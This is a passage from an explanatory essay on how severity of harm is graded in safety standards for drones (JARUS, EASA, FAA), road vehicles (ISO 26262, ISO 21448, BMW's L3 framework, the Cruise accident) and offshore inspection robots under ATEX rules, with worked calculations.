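If a small drone at integrity level I or II flies within a kilometre of an outdoor gathering of 40,000 to 400,000 people, its operator needs stronger measures to keep it inside its area, but the integrity level doesn't change. This resembles the compromise in which a firm grades by probable harm but still takes precautions against a rare disaster.

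### The arithmetic behind the classes

The ground risk classes depend on the critical area, the patch of ground in which a crashing drone would hit anyone standing there. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives it as 6.5 square metres for a drone up to one metre across, 65 for one up to three metres and 650 for one up to eight metres. If everyone in this area dies, and people are spread evenly over the ground, then roughly

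P(death | loss of control) = critical area × people per unit of area

Near the village, this gives 0.0000065 km² × 1,000 people per km² = 0.0065 deaths per loss of control, or about one in 154. To meet the target of one death per million flight hours, the drone could lose control only once in 6,500 hours. Over the farmland, the figure is 0.00013, so the drone could lose control once in 130 hours and still meet the target. These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not official requirements, since JARUS doesn't define its integrity levels by a failure rate.

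The calculation also explains why each step right or down in the table normally raises the class by one. Each column has ten times the critical area of the column to its left, and each row usually allows ten times as many people as the row above. The invented probability of death used earlier for the mapping drone, 0.0002 after a loss of control, corresponds to about 31 people per square kilometre.

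EASA calculates the critical area from the geometry of a crash. In the standard model, the drone descends at 35 degrees, so it is low enough to hit a 1.8-metre person over the last 2.6 metres of ground it crosses before impact. Allowing for the widths of both the person and the drone, EASA gets a critical area of about 5.1 square metres for a one-metre drone. Larger drones may also slide along the ground, but EASA stops counting the slide as deadly once the drone's kinetic energy falls below 290 joules, which for a ten-kilogram drone happens at about 7.6 metres per second.

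Operators may calculate a drone's critical area themselves if the table overstates it. In one of EASA's examples, a drone 3.4 metres across belongs in the eight-metre column by size. Because its critical area is only 62 square metres, its operator may use the three-metre column instead, which lowers the class by one.

For rotor drones that fall steeply, EASA calculates the impact energy as if the drone had reached its maximum falling speed, because the method should assume "the worst credible case impact". The grade combines this pessimistic assumption with a realistic estimate of how many people are below.

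This approach leaves out some harms. A drone that often broke people's bones but never killed anyone could meet the target. JARUS leaves damage to critical infrastructure, such as a power station, to a separate assessment. The calculation also covers only people the drone hits, not drivers who crash because it landed on a motorway. JARUS's descriptions of population density mostly refer to homes and other buildings, so an analyst who relied on them might treat a busy motorway through farmland as almost empty. An operator with local knowledge can correct the figure, but has little incentive to if the correction raises the class.

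### American limits on impact energy

JARUS assumes the drone has lost control and estimates how likely it is to kill someone. For most flights over people, the United States instead sets limits by assuming the drone has already hit someone.

The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) allows routine flights over people under certain conditions. There are four categories, which Rupprecht Law, a legal practice that specialises in drones, summarises roughly as follows:

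| Category | Main condition for the drone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 250 grams |
| 2 | Injures less than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) |
| 3 | Injures less than a rigid object that transfers 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), with extra limits on where and how it flies |
| 4 | Has FAA certification |

Drones in the first three categories must also have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

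These limits are low. A rigid four-kilogram weight has 34 joules of kinetic energy after falling 86 centimetres, and 15 joules after 38 centimetres. The mapping drone has 800 joules at its top speed.

But the official text, eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations*, limits the injury a drone can cause, not the drone's total energy. A drone with plastic arms may bend or break when it hits someone, transferring less energy than a steel block of the same weight and speed. Analysts who treated the two as equally dangerous would overestimate the harm from the drone, so manufacturers can benefit from testing the drone itself.

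The injury limit doesn't depend on how many people are below or how reliable the drone is. Ignoring reliability is consistent with keeping the failure rate out of the grade, but it could keep a very reliable heavy drone from flying over even one person. Category 4 provides an alternative. Rupprecht Law explains that the first three categories reduce the energy of an impact, while the fourth reduces its likelihood and so can allow a heavier aircraft.

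### Measuring the injury

European operators can also use injury measurements to lower their drone's ground risk class. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2024) proposes ways to show that a parachute or another safeguard qualifies for the full two-point reduction. Operators must assume that the drone has lost control, and they can't argue that it probably won't hit anyone, because the ground risk class already includes that probability.

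Two points require a 99 per cent reduction in risk. Operators can make the critical area smaller, make the impact less deadly, or do both:

P(death | impact) × (new critical area ÷ original critical area) ≤ 0.01

For example, the drone meets this condition if one impact in ten is fatal and the safeguard reduces the critical area to a tenth.

Estimating how often an impact is fatal is harder. EASA acknowledges that there is no simple measure for a collision between a small aircraft and a person, and suggests borrowing tests and injury measures from the car industry. One such measure is the head injury criterion, a score based on how strongly and for how long the head accelerates.

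| What the operator wants to show | Example limits for the head |
|---|---|
| The impact alone is safe enough for the full reduction | Acceleration of 198 g and an injury score of 600 |
| At most a 30 per cent chance of serious injury, with a critical area one-tenth the size | Acceleration of 237 g and an injury score of 1,170 |

EASA refers manufacturers to criteria and thresholds from ground-collision research by ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA. EASA also offers simpler energy limits for operators who don't want to run injury tests. One option, for a drone with a smaller critical area, limits energy to 175 joules at impact or 80 joules transferred to the person. The higher limit for impact energy makes sense if the person absorbs less than half of it.

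The proposal gives the American limit as "11 Joules (25 lb*ft)", which appears to be a unit mistake, since 25 foot-pounds is about 34 joules. A drone designed to the 11-joule figure would meet a limit about three times as strict as the 25 foot-pound one. The 11 may have come from Category 2, whose limit is 11 foot-pounds.

A severity grade must account for the chance that the drone hits someone as well as the chance of injury if it does. If the drone hits someone in one of every 50 losses of control, as in the earlier calculation, a 30 per cent chance of serious injury per impact means a 0.6 per cent chance per loss of control.

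Test results also depend on the conditions that the operator assumes. If a safeguard doesn't need to switch on, EASA has operators use the speed expected in "the most severe and probable scenario". This is close to grading by the worst probable outcome, although EASA gives no figure for "probable". For a parachute, they combine the speed of descent with the wind speed:

energy = ½ × mass × (descent speed² + wind speed²)

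If the mapping drone comes down under its parachute at 5 metres per second in still air, it hits the ground with 50 joules of kinetic energy. A wind of 3.9 metres per second (about 14 kilometres per hour) raises that to 80 joules, EASA's limit for claiming the full two-point reduction based on a gentler impact alone. In stronger wind, the parachute would not justify both points on that basis.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

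The FAA is preparing separate rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under review by a White House office since July and was due by 7 December.

The proposal takes more account of the people below. According to *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal has five categories of population density and would not allow flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards instead of getting traditional FAA airworthiness certificates, and would set the speed and weather limits themselves.

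DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the proposed weight limits for operators with the simpler of two kinds of approval. A delivery drone could weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and an agricultural drone up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Grading drones only by the harm they could conceivably do would have given the FAA reason to restrict agricultural drones more. Their higher limit makes sense if they fly mainly over fields and delivery drones fly mainly near homes.

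Midair collisions have been more contentious. Ryan explains that under the FAA's proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, except in places such as busy airspace and areas near airports. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for how to avoid collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

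### When the drone works but misreads its surroundings

A drone whose motors stop will fall roughly where it is, but one that misreads its surroundings can keep flying under power and may steer into a wall, a person or another aircraft.

At its top speed, the mapping drone would hit someone with 800 joules of energy. That is half the energy it would have after a long fall, where EASA's formula gives a maximum speed of about 28 metres per second. The perception failure can therefore make an impact more likely, but the worst impact is still the one from a long fall.

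One reason is the angle of impact. If the drone's neural network mistook rising ground for level ground and the drone flew into it at 5 degrees instead of 35, the drone would be at or below head height for the last 21 metres of its path. EASA's formula for a one-metre drone would then give a critical area of about 34 square metres, more than five times the standard figure.

People may also be concentrated where the drone is most likely to make a mistake. JARUS suggests maps with squares at least 200 metres wide for drones that fly below 500 feet. If the only person in such a square is a child playing in a garden, the map shows 25 people per square kilometre. But if the garden covers 100 square metres and a delivery drone is lowering a parcel into it, the density there is 10,000 per square kilometre, which would raise the ground risk class from 3 to 6. A motor failure at a random point on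 the route probably wouldn't harm the child, but when a neural network mistakes the child for part of the lawn, the drone is already close to the child.

Perception failures can also defeat safeguards. A parachute that opens when the drone tumbles or falls will stay closed if the drone flies steadily into a wall. Suppose half of all losses of control are perception failures of this kind, and the parachute prevents 99 per cent of deaths in the other half. If both halves are otherwise equally deadly, the parachute prevents only 49.5 per cent of deaths overall. This is well short of the tenfold reduction, or 90 per cent, that a single point represents, even though the parachute might pass every drop test.

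The same problem affects the boundary around the flight. Over the flooded field, the mapping drone's network may estimate that the drone is inside its permitted area while it is heading for the motorway. A system that ends the flight at the boundary won't work if it uses that estimate, but it could work with its own satellite receiver.

For the same reason, an operator who claims a point for watching the ground would need something other than that network to detect people there.

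## Road vehicles: severity, exposure and the missing driver

Car makers rate how severe a harm would be, whereas European drone operators start with a fixed harm, someone's death, and work out how likely it is. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, car makers combine the severity rating with two others to get an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D.

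### How three ratings become a letter

Analysts pair a hazard, such as a car that brakes for no reason, with a driving situation, such as a motorway with traffic close behind. They give each pair three ratings.

| Rating | What analysts estimate | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the resulting crash would hurt people | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure | How often vehicles are in that situation, or for how much of the time | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) |
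| Controllability | Whether the driver or other people could still avoid the harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

The standard uses a table to convert the ratings into a letter, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and the manufacturer's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

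None of the ratings depends on how often the brakes malfunction. Because exposure and controllability count as much as severity, a fatal hazard can get a low letter or none. For example, S3 with E1 and C2 adds up to only 6. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, points this out in a study of lane-centring systems, which steer a car to keep it in its lane. When an S3 hazard has a low letter, the situation is rare or easy to control, but the injuries would be just as bad.

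NHTSA's analysts considered 48 driving situations and gave each hazard the highest letter it received in any of them, so the result depends on how analysts divide up the situations. In a study of automated systems for buses, the US Federal Transit Administration warns that a very detailed situation can be so rare that it lowers the ASIL inappropriately. For example, a deadly fault that nobody can control gets a D on motorways in general. On a motorway at night, in heavy rain, beside a lorry, exposure might be only E1, which would make it an A. A team that divided all motorway driving into such narrow situations would never give the fault a D, even though many people drive on motorways every day.

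### A cut-off of 10 per cent

ISO 26262 describes the severity classes in words, but it also offers an optional numerical method based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). Doctors and crash researchers use the AIS to rate individual injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).

| Class | Probability of injury |
|---|---|
| S0 | Less than 10% for any injury |
| S1 | More than 10% for an injury of AIS 1 or above |
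| S2 | More than 10% for an injury of AIS 3 or above |
| S3 | More than 10% for an injury of AIS 5 or above |

A crash's severity is the highest class that applies, which means grading it by its worst probable outcome with a cut-off of 10 per cent. Suppose a type of crash has a 60 per cent chance of injuring someone, a 15 per cent chance of causing an injury of AIS 3 or higher, and a 4 per cent chance of causing one of AIS 5 or higher. Its class is S2. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, it would be S3.

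Car makers apply the 10 per cent cut-off only once a crash has happened, which helps explain why it is so much higher than the FAA's one in 100 billion. If one unwanted braking in 50 causes a crash, a 10 per cent chance of a critical injury in the crash is a 0.2 per cent chance per malfunction. Even so, a type of crash that critically injures one victim in 12, or about 8 per cent, falls below the cut-off for the top class.

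Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that the standard lets manufacturers use other scales instead, such as the Injury Severity Score, so two companies could classify the same crash differently.

Analysts can estimate the injuries with what *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing automated driving, calls the Delta-V method. They calculate how much the collision changes each vehicle's velocity, then use crash statistics to find the usual injuries for that change. If one car runs into the back of another of the same weight and they stay together, each car's velocity changes by half the difference in their speeds. If a 1.5-tonne car runs into a 30-tonne lorry, the car's velocity changes by about 95 per cent of the difference.

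### The same fault at walking pace and on a motorway

*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that help with this kind of analysis, gives a simpler rule of thumb. A difference in speed of less than 15 km/h is S1, 15 to 30 km/h is S2, and 30 km/h or more is S3. Cases involving pedestrians or cyclists are always S3.

Suppose a car's radar is faulty. It sometimes reports an obstacle that isn't there, which makes the car brake hard, and sometimes fails to report a pedestrian. The ratings below are illustrative.

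| Fault and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted braking at 5 km/h in a queue | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |
| Unwanted braking at 120 km/h, traffic close behind | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Missed pedestrian at 5 km/h in a car park | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |
| Missed pedestrian at 120 km/h on a motorway | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |

In the queue, the driver behind can easily stop, and a bump at 5 km/h rarely hurts anyone. On the motorway, the car behind may still be going more than 30 km/h faster when it hits. The C is at the top of the B to C range that the Federal Transit Administration reports from industry guidance for unwanted braking in light vehicles.

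The missed pedestrian gets an A in both the car park and the motorway case, although the car park collision would probably leave bruises and the motorway collision would almost certainly kill. The motorway collision gets a low letter because drivers hardly ever meet a pedestrian there. The car park rating assumes that fewer than 10 per cent of people hit at walking pace suffer an injury of AIS 3 or above. Under the *SAFARI* rule, the car park collision would be rated S3 and its letter would be C. That rule is closer to grading by conceivable harm, since a car can kill someone at walking pace if they fall under a wheel.

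For an ordinary car, this disagreement makes little difference. The same radar could miss a pedestrian at 50 km/h in a city, where the ratings might be S3, E4 and C3, so the fault would get a D whatever grade it gets in car parks. The low grades matter for vehicles that operate only in low-speed or empty places.

Unwanted braking that harms nobody in a queue of cars could injure people inside a bus. The Federal Transit Administration cites research in which standing passengers without support lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g, far gentler than an emergency stop. However, the agency gives buses better controllability ratings because their drivers are trained. Its analysts rated unwanted acceleration C for cruise control, because a bus going over 30 mph (48 km/h) could well hit a pedestrian or cyclist, but A for a system that parks the bus in a yard.

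### Delivery vans in a depot

In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) rated a system that moves empty delivery vans around a depot, for example from a drop-off lane to a charging point. The depot's cameras and laser scanners monitor the floor, and a central computer sends each van its path. The vans also have their own sensors and can brake for obstacles.

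They considered speeds below 10 mph (16 km/h) and from 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h), in depots that keep people away from the vans and in depots that don't. These are the results for the three combinations they published.

| What has to work | Slow, access restricted | Fast, access restricted | Fast, access open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van's own obstacle detection | QM | QM | B |
| Van's brakes | QM | QM | B |
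| Limits on speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| Radio link | QM | QM | A |
| Depot's sensors | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop | QM | A | C |

Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with slow vans and restricted access, but their table suggests that restricting access matters more than keeping the vans slow. Only two of the six letters rise, each by one step, when the vans speed up but people stay out, while all six rise when people can walk among the fast vans. The comparison is incomplete because they give no results for slow vans among people. They also don't publish the three ratings behind each letter. Every total from 3 to 6 is QM, so a severity rating could rise without changing the result.

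The limit on speed needs an A even for slow vans, probably because the other results in that column depend on it. If a van accelerates by mistake, the severity ratings that assume low speed no longer apply. An operator who lowers a grade by promising to drive slowly has to show that the vehicle can't go faster.

The fast ratings are cautious about speed because they assume a life-threatening impact at 25 mph, although the depot's limit is 15 mph (24 km/h). The rule for lost radio contact is much less cautious. Pandey and colleagues let a van continue for up to three seconds before it has to stop, because they calculate that it travels 10 metres, the range of its own sensors, in that time. At 15 mph it travels about 20 metres.

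### When nobody is driving

The controllability rating was designed for vehicles with a driver. A fault is C2 if at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, and C3 if fewer can. According to NHTSA, ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on rating vehicles that drive themselves, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's analysts therefore gave every fault in a fully driverless vehicle the worst rating, C3. Pedestrians and other drivers may still get out of the way, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* warns that their ability to control the situation is often limited.

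Removing the driver can raise the ASIL considerably. If a car drifts slowly towards the edge of a motorway, almost any attentive driver will correct it, so the fault might be rated S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. Without a driver, the same fault becomes ASIL D.

Yet C3 can also understate the effect of removing the driver. Suppose 85 per cent of drivers could recover from a certain fault. The fault is already rated C3, and 15 per cent of malfunctions end in a crash. If nobody is driving and other road users can't help, every malfunction ends in a crash. Crashes become almost seven times as frequent, but the C3 rating and the ASIL letter stay the same.

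A driver in the seat may still be unable to help if they have stopped paying attention, and NHTSA's analysts considered this case separately for driver-assistance systems. They cite a study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and other studies suggesting that a driver's attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in ten. For an inattentive driver on a fast road, the analysts rated insufficient steering S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D.

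A backup computer could replace the driver, but NHTSA's analysts didn't count it when rating controllability, because no rule requires driverless vehicles to have one. They treated redundancy as part of the solution, to be designed once they knew from the letter how reliable it needed to be. The guidance may improve, since ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that contains the ratings, is due for revision. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, lists the new version as a working draft.

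### Harm from a car that works as designed

ISO 26262 clearly covers the faulty radar unit because something in it has broken. If the radar works but a neural network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the harm is the same, but ISO 26262 doesn't apply because it doesn't cover how well a system performs when it has no fault. Engineers assess that under ISO 21448, which deals with shortcomings in how a vehicle perceives its surroundings and makes decisions.

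Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain the reason for the split. Engineers who use ISO 26262 assume that the specification is safe and look for departures from it. If the specification doesn't say that a car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed doesn't count as a malfunction. The engineers are also supposed to correct every error they find. That works for a wiring fault, but correction can't make a vision system recognise every pedestrian in every kind of light.

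Analysts who use ISO 21448 borrow the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, but they also need a limit on how often the system may make an error. *STEAM & MoSAFE* suggests a maximum crash rate for each severity class, which could be expressed as an average distance between crashes. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the borrowing has left gaps. ISO 21448 applies the terms "risk" and "acceptance criterion" to dangerous behaviour as well as to harm, but doesn't define them for behaviour. A limit on how often a car fails to brake is very different from a limit on how often it injures someone, since many failures to brake hurt nobody.

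The division works reasonably well for driver assistance. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping system, the driver couldn't control a violent turn of the wheel, so a simple limiter, built to ASIL D, prevents it. The driver can correct a gentler drift, and engineers might accept one every 1,000 hours. But if the driver isn't watching, the perception system has to be free of faults and also perform very well. Werling and colleagues therefore assess dangerous behaviour regardless of its cause. If a car brakes unnecessarily, the driver behind faces the same danger whether the cause is a software bug, a corrupted bit in memory or a misread image.

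### BMW's limits for each level of injury

Werling and colleagues developed this framework for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the person at the wheel looks away. They use three injury levels: light or worse (AIS 1 and above), severe or worse (AIS 3 and above), and fatal (AIS 5 and above). The dividing lines are the same as in ISO 26262, but each level has a maximum rate per hour instead of a 10 per cent cut-off. The system must also cause fewer injuries than human drivers at every level, with a safety margin.

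BMW's engineers use illustrative figures in which a billion hours of human driving lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. Before the safety margin, the limits per billion hours are therefore 900 injuries or deaths, 150 severe injuries or deaths, and 10 deaths. Only crashes that the system causes count towards these limits, which excludes collisions that result from someone else's misconduct and that the system couldn't have prevented.

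In one example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car doesn't react. To find the rate of deaths, engineers multiply four quantities:

situations per hour × P(no reaction) × P(collision) × P(death)

The situation arises once every 50 hours. If the car never reacts, it always hits the vehicle, and one such collision in ten is fatal, which gives 1/50 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour. The engineers allow one death per billion hours from this situation, so the car may fail to react at most once in every two million times it arises.

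The same situation is rated only ASIL B under ISO 26262, because its ratings are S3, E2 and C3. Yet a system that fails to react once in two million times, in a situation that arises every 50 hours, has one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. That rate is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in IEC 61508, the general industrial standard.

The example also shows how much can depend on the cut-off. If 9 per cent of these collisions were fatal instead of 10, the severity would be S2 and the letter would drop to A. But the permitted failure rate in BMW's calculation would rise only slightly, from one in 2 million to one in 1.8 million.

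BMW's engineers can still dismiss a far-fetched accident by calculating that it would rarely cause severe injury. For example, a tree could fall between the automated car and the one ahead. The engineers found one report of a tree falling on a German motorway in ten years and doubled that rate to be safe. They estimated that, even if the car never reacted, such an accident would severely injure someone 0.6 times per billion hours. This is 0.4 per cent of the limit of 150, so they accept the risk without designing a safeguard.

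This method avoids the sudden jumps between classes but needs much more data. To show directly that the car fails to react at most once in two million times, BMW would have to stage the blocked lane about two million times without a failure. Werling and colleagues instead propose that camera, radar and laser sensors each check for the obstacle, and that the car brake if two of the three detect it. They can then test each sensor less, provided the sensors don't tend to miss the same things.

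### A lorry that counts as five cars

ISO 26262 has no class above S3, so a crash that kills one person has the same severity as one that kills ten. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, instead uses a severity weight equal to the average number of people who die when a failure is fatal. Perrone, who founded a company that makes self-driving technology, sets the weight at 1 for a private car, 2 for a robotaxi and 5 for a lorry on a highway.

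These are Perrone's own estimates, and the argument for the 5 mixes average and worst-case grading. The weight is supposed to be an average, but Perrone defends it by saying that a single lorry at highway speed can cause a mass-casualty accident, which would be true even if most fatal lorry crashes killed only one person.

The severity weight is an uncertain estimate, yet it can decide whether a vehicle looks practical at all in Perrone's forecast. If a lorry kills five times as many people per fatal crash, its fatal crashes must be five times rarer to produce the same number of deaths. Failures in Perrone's model become rarer only slowly as testing continues, so a weight of 5 multiplies the required test distance by 56. Even with an allowance for highways being simpler than cities, lorries need about 225 years of testing, compared with about 10 for private cars.

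### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her at nearly 19 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. It then began pulling over to the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching almost 8 mph (12 km/h) before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

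Exponent, a consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible because it clears the road. A camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software failed to keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known some kind of collision had happened and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

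Much of the worst harm came from this second movement, which a conventional analysis could easily miss. In the depot study, all eight hazardous events end with "collision with pedestrian", and Pandey and colleagues don't consider what the van does next. If Cruise's analysts had listed the hazard as "pulls over when it should stay still", most outcomes would have looked harmless, since the car moves slowly and usually nobody is under it. If they had listed it as "drives off with a person underneath", a severe injury would have been highly probable, but that situation is so rare that its exposure might be E1. With S3 and C3, E1 gives ASIL A, and E0 gives no ASIL.

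In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company estimated that without the change, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives 50 million miles a year, that estimate implies between one such collision every two years and five a year.

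Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Injuries from driverless fleets

We can learn little from the accident about how often driverless cars hurt people overall. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, another robotaxi company, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas (with an uncertainty range of 39 to 99 per cent), and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction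 in serious-injury crashes was about 90 per cent.

The data come from Waymo, but its researchers made the comparison harder for the company by counting crashes no matter who was at fault. BMW's engineers exclude crashes that their system couldn't have prevented. Waymo's method would count both impacts in San Francisco against the taxi as part of one crash. BMW's method might exclude the first impact if the taxi had no chance to avoid it, but it would still count the dragging.

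A rare hazard may not show up even in 127 million miles of driving. If another fleet had a flaw that made a vehicle drag someone once every 100 million miles on average, there would be a 28 per cent chance of no such incident in 127 million miles. The fleet's injury record could look excellent while the flaw remained.

Analysts also cannot derive a severity grade from injuries per mile, because that figure depends partly on how often the cars malfunction. To set a grade, they would need to know what happened after each malfunction, including the many that hurt nobody.

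## Inspection robots: harm from the machine and harm from a missed defect

An inspection robot can hurt people by hitting them, as a driverless car can, but it can also hurt them by reporting that a cracked pipe is sound. The pipe may then break months later, when the robot is somewhere else. Analysts have to grade these two malfunctions separately, because they lead to different harms and need different safeguards.

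A hypothetical 30-kilogram robot walks around a fixed offshore gas platform on four legs and photographs the pipes. One neural network checks the pictures for cracks, and another decides where the robot puts its feet. All the figures for this robot are invented, and the cut-off is one malfunction in 1,000.

### Damage by the robot itself

Sometimes the robot misjudges a step and falls down a staircase, usually with nobody below it. Suppose one fall in 200 hurts someone, and one in 20 of those injuries is serious. The probability that a fall causes any injury is then 0.5 per cent, which is above the cut-off. The probability that it causes a serious injury is 0.025 per cent, which is below the cut-off, so a fall is graded as minor.

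Other accidents could be worse. If a two-kilogram battery comes loose and falls 15 metres from a walkway, it lands with about 290 joules of energy, more than eight times the American limit for category 3 drones. The grade would depend on how often people work underneath.

A robot that stops on the only staircase is usually a nuisance, but it could endanger people during an evacuation. In a nuclear plant, someone may also have to enter a radioactive area to fetch it. According to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an operator is unlikely to be able to justify automating a task if recovering from the AI's failures is far more dangerous than the task itself.

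### How rare a fault the robot must survive

Explosions are the main exception to this pattern of mostly mild harm. Methane can explode when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air, and 0.28 millijoules is enough to ignite it (Lundteigen, 2026, *ATEX Directives and Ex Equipment*). A fall that breaks the robot's battery housing could release far more energy than that.

The European Union (2026) has a directive on equipment for places where gas or dust could explode. Outside mines, it divides equipment into three categories, which differ in the faults the equipment must survive without causing an explosion. The hours in this table are Lundteigen's typical figures for gas.

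| Category | How often gas is present | Example | What the equipment must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rarely and briefly, under 10 hours a year | Around valves and flanges | Normal operation |
| 2 | Occasionally, 10 to 1,000 hours a year | Vents from storage tanks | Frequent disturbances, and faults that designers normally have to consider |
| 1 | Often or continuously, over 1,000 hours a year | Inside tanks | Rare incidents, including two independent faults or the failure of one means of protection |

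The harm is an explosion in every category, so severity doesn't affect which one is chosen. The operator chooses a category according to how often gas is present, and the category determines how rare a fault must be before the manufacturer may ignore it. In effect, the cut-off applies to the malfunction rather than the resulting harm. The cut-off isn't given as a number, so manufacturers have to judge which faults are rare enough. But they can't avoid the top category by arguing that their equipment seldom fails, because the category depends on where the equipment is used.

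The categories make sense because a spark is more likely to cause an explosion where gas is present more often. Suppose a robot produces a dangerous spark once in ten years of continuous work, at a random moment. In an area with gas for 10 hours a year, it would cause an explosion about once in 8,800 years. In an area with gas for 1,000 hours a year, it would cause one about every 88 years, so its sparks would have to be 100 times rarer to keep the risk the same as in the first area.

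This calculation assumes that sparks and gas are unrelated, which isn't true if the operator sends the robot to look for a leak. Suppose one fall in 1,000 breaks the battery housing and ignites any gas nearby. If the area has gas in it for 10 hours a year, about one fall in 880,000 on routine visits would cause an explosion. During a search for a real leak, it could be one in 1,000, which reaches the cut-off. If the explosion would kill someone, a fall during that search is graded fatal instead of minor.

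For mines, the European Union distinguishes between equipment that must keep working in gas and equipment that operators are supposed to switch off. A robot that searches for leaks has to keep working there, so its operator should choose protection suited to conditions during a leak rather than average conditions.

The network that places the robot's feet also makes it harder to choose a category. Category 2 equipment has to survive frequent disturbances as well as faults. A badly placed foot isn't an equipment fault in the usual sense, since nothing has broken, but if the robot falls every week, its manufacturer can hardly treat falls as rare.

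The directive also limits how much safety can depend on software. Manufacturers must take special account of software faults, and safety devices must work independently of the ordinary controls. Safety switches should generally act directly, without a software command. A battery housing that survives the fall prevents an explosion regardless of the network's error.

### A crack that the robot reports as sound

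Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen, in *Reliable Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, warn that offshore robots could overlook corrosion, cracks or chemical leaks, with potentially catastrophic effects on the environment. Since the harm comes later, other people or instruments may still find the defect in time. The probability of harm is therefore

P(harm | missed crack) = P(no other check finds it in time) × P(pipe breaks | nobody finds it) × P(harm | break)

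Suppose one in ten undiscovered cracks breaks the pipe before the operator replaces it. Of every 20 breaks, one kills someone, three cause a serious injury, four cause a minor injury and 12 hurt nobody.

Before the operator bought the robot, two teams inspected every pipe independently, and each found 90 per cent of the cracks. The operator can keep both teams and treat the robot's findings as advice, replace one team with the robot, or rely on the robot alone.

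| Robot's role | Chance that other checks miss the crack | Any injury or death | Serious injury or death | Death | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alongside both teams | 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | No injury |
| One of two inspections | 10% | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | Serious |
| Only inspection | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.005 | Fatal |

In every row, the robot, its software and the crack are the same, and the network is assumed to have missed the crack.

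A fall on a routine visit has a minor grade in all three roles. If the robot only gives advice, its manufacturer should therefore worry more about falls than about missed cracks. Once the robot replaces an inspection team, a missed crack has the higher grade, and the operator needs stronger evidence that the network finds cracks, which improving the robot's stair climbing would not provide.

### When the other inspection is not independent

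The serious grade in the middle row is based on the remaining team finding 90 per cent of the cracks the robot misses. That may be harder than finding 90 per cent of all cracks, because paint or poor light can hide the same crack from both a camera and a person. If the team finds only 75 per cent of the cracks the robot misses, the probability of a death rises to 0.00125 and the grade becomes fatal.

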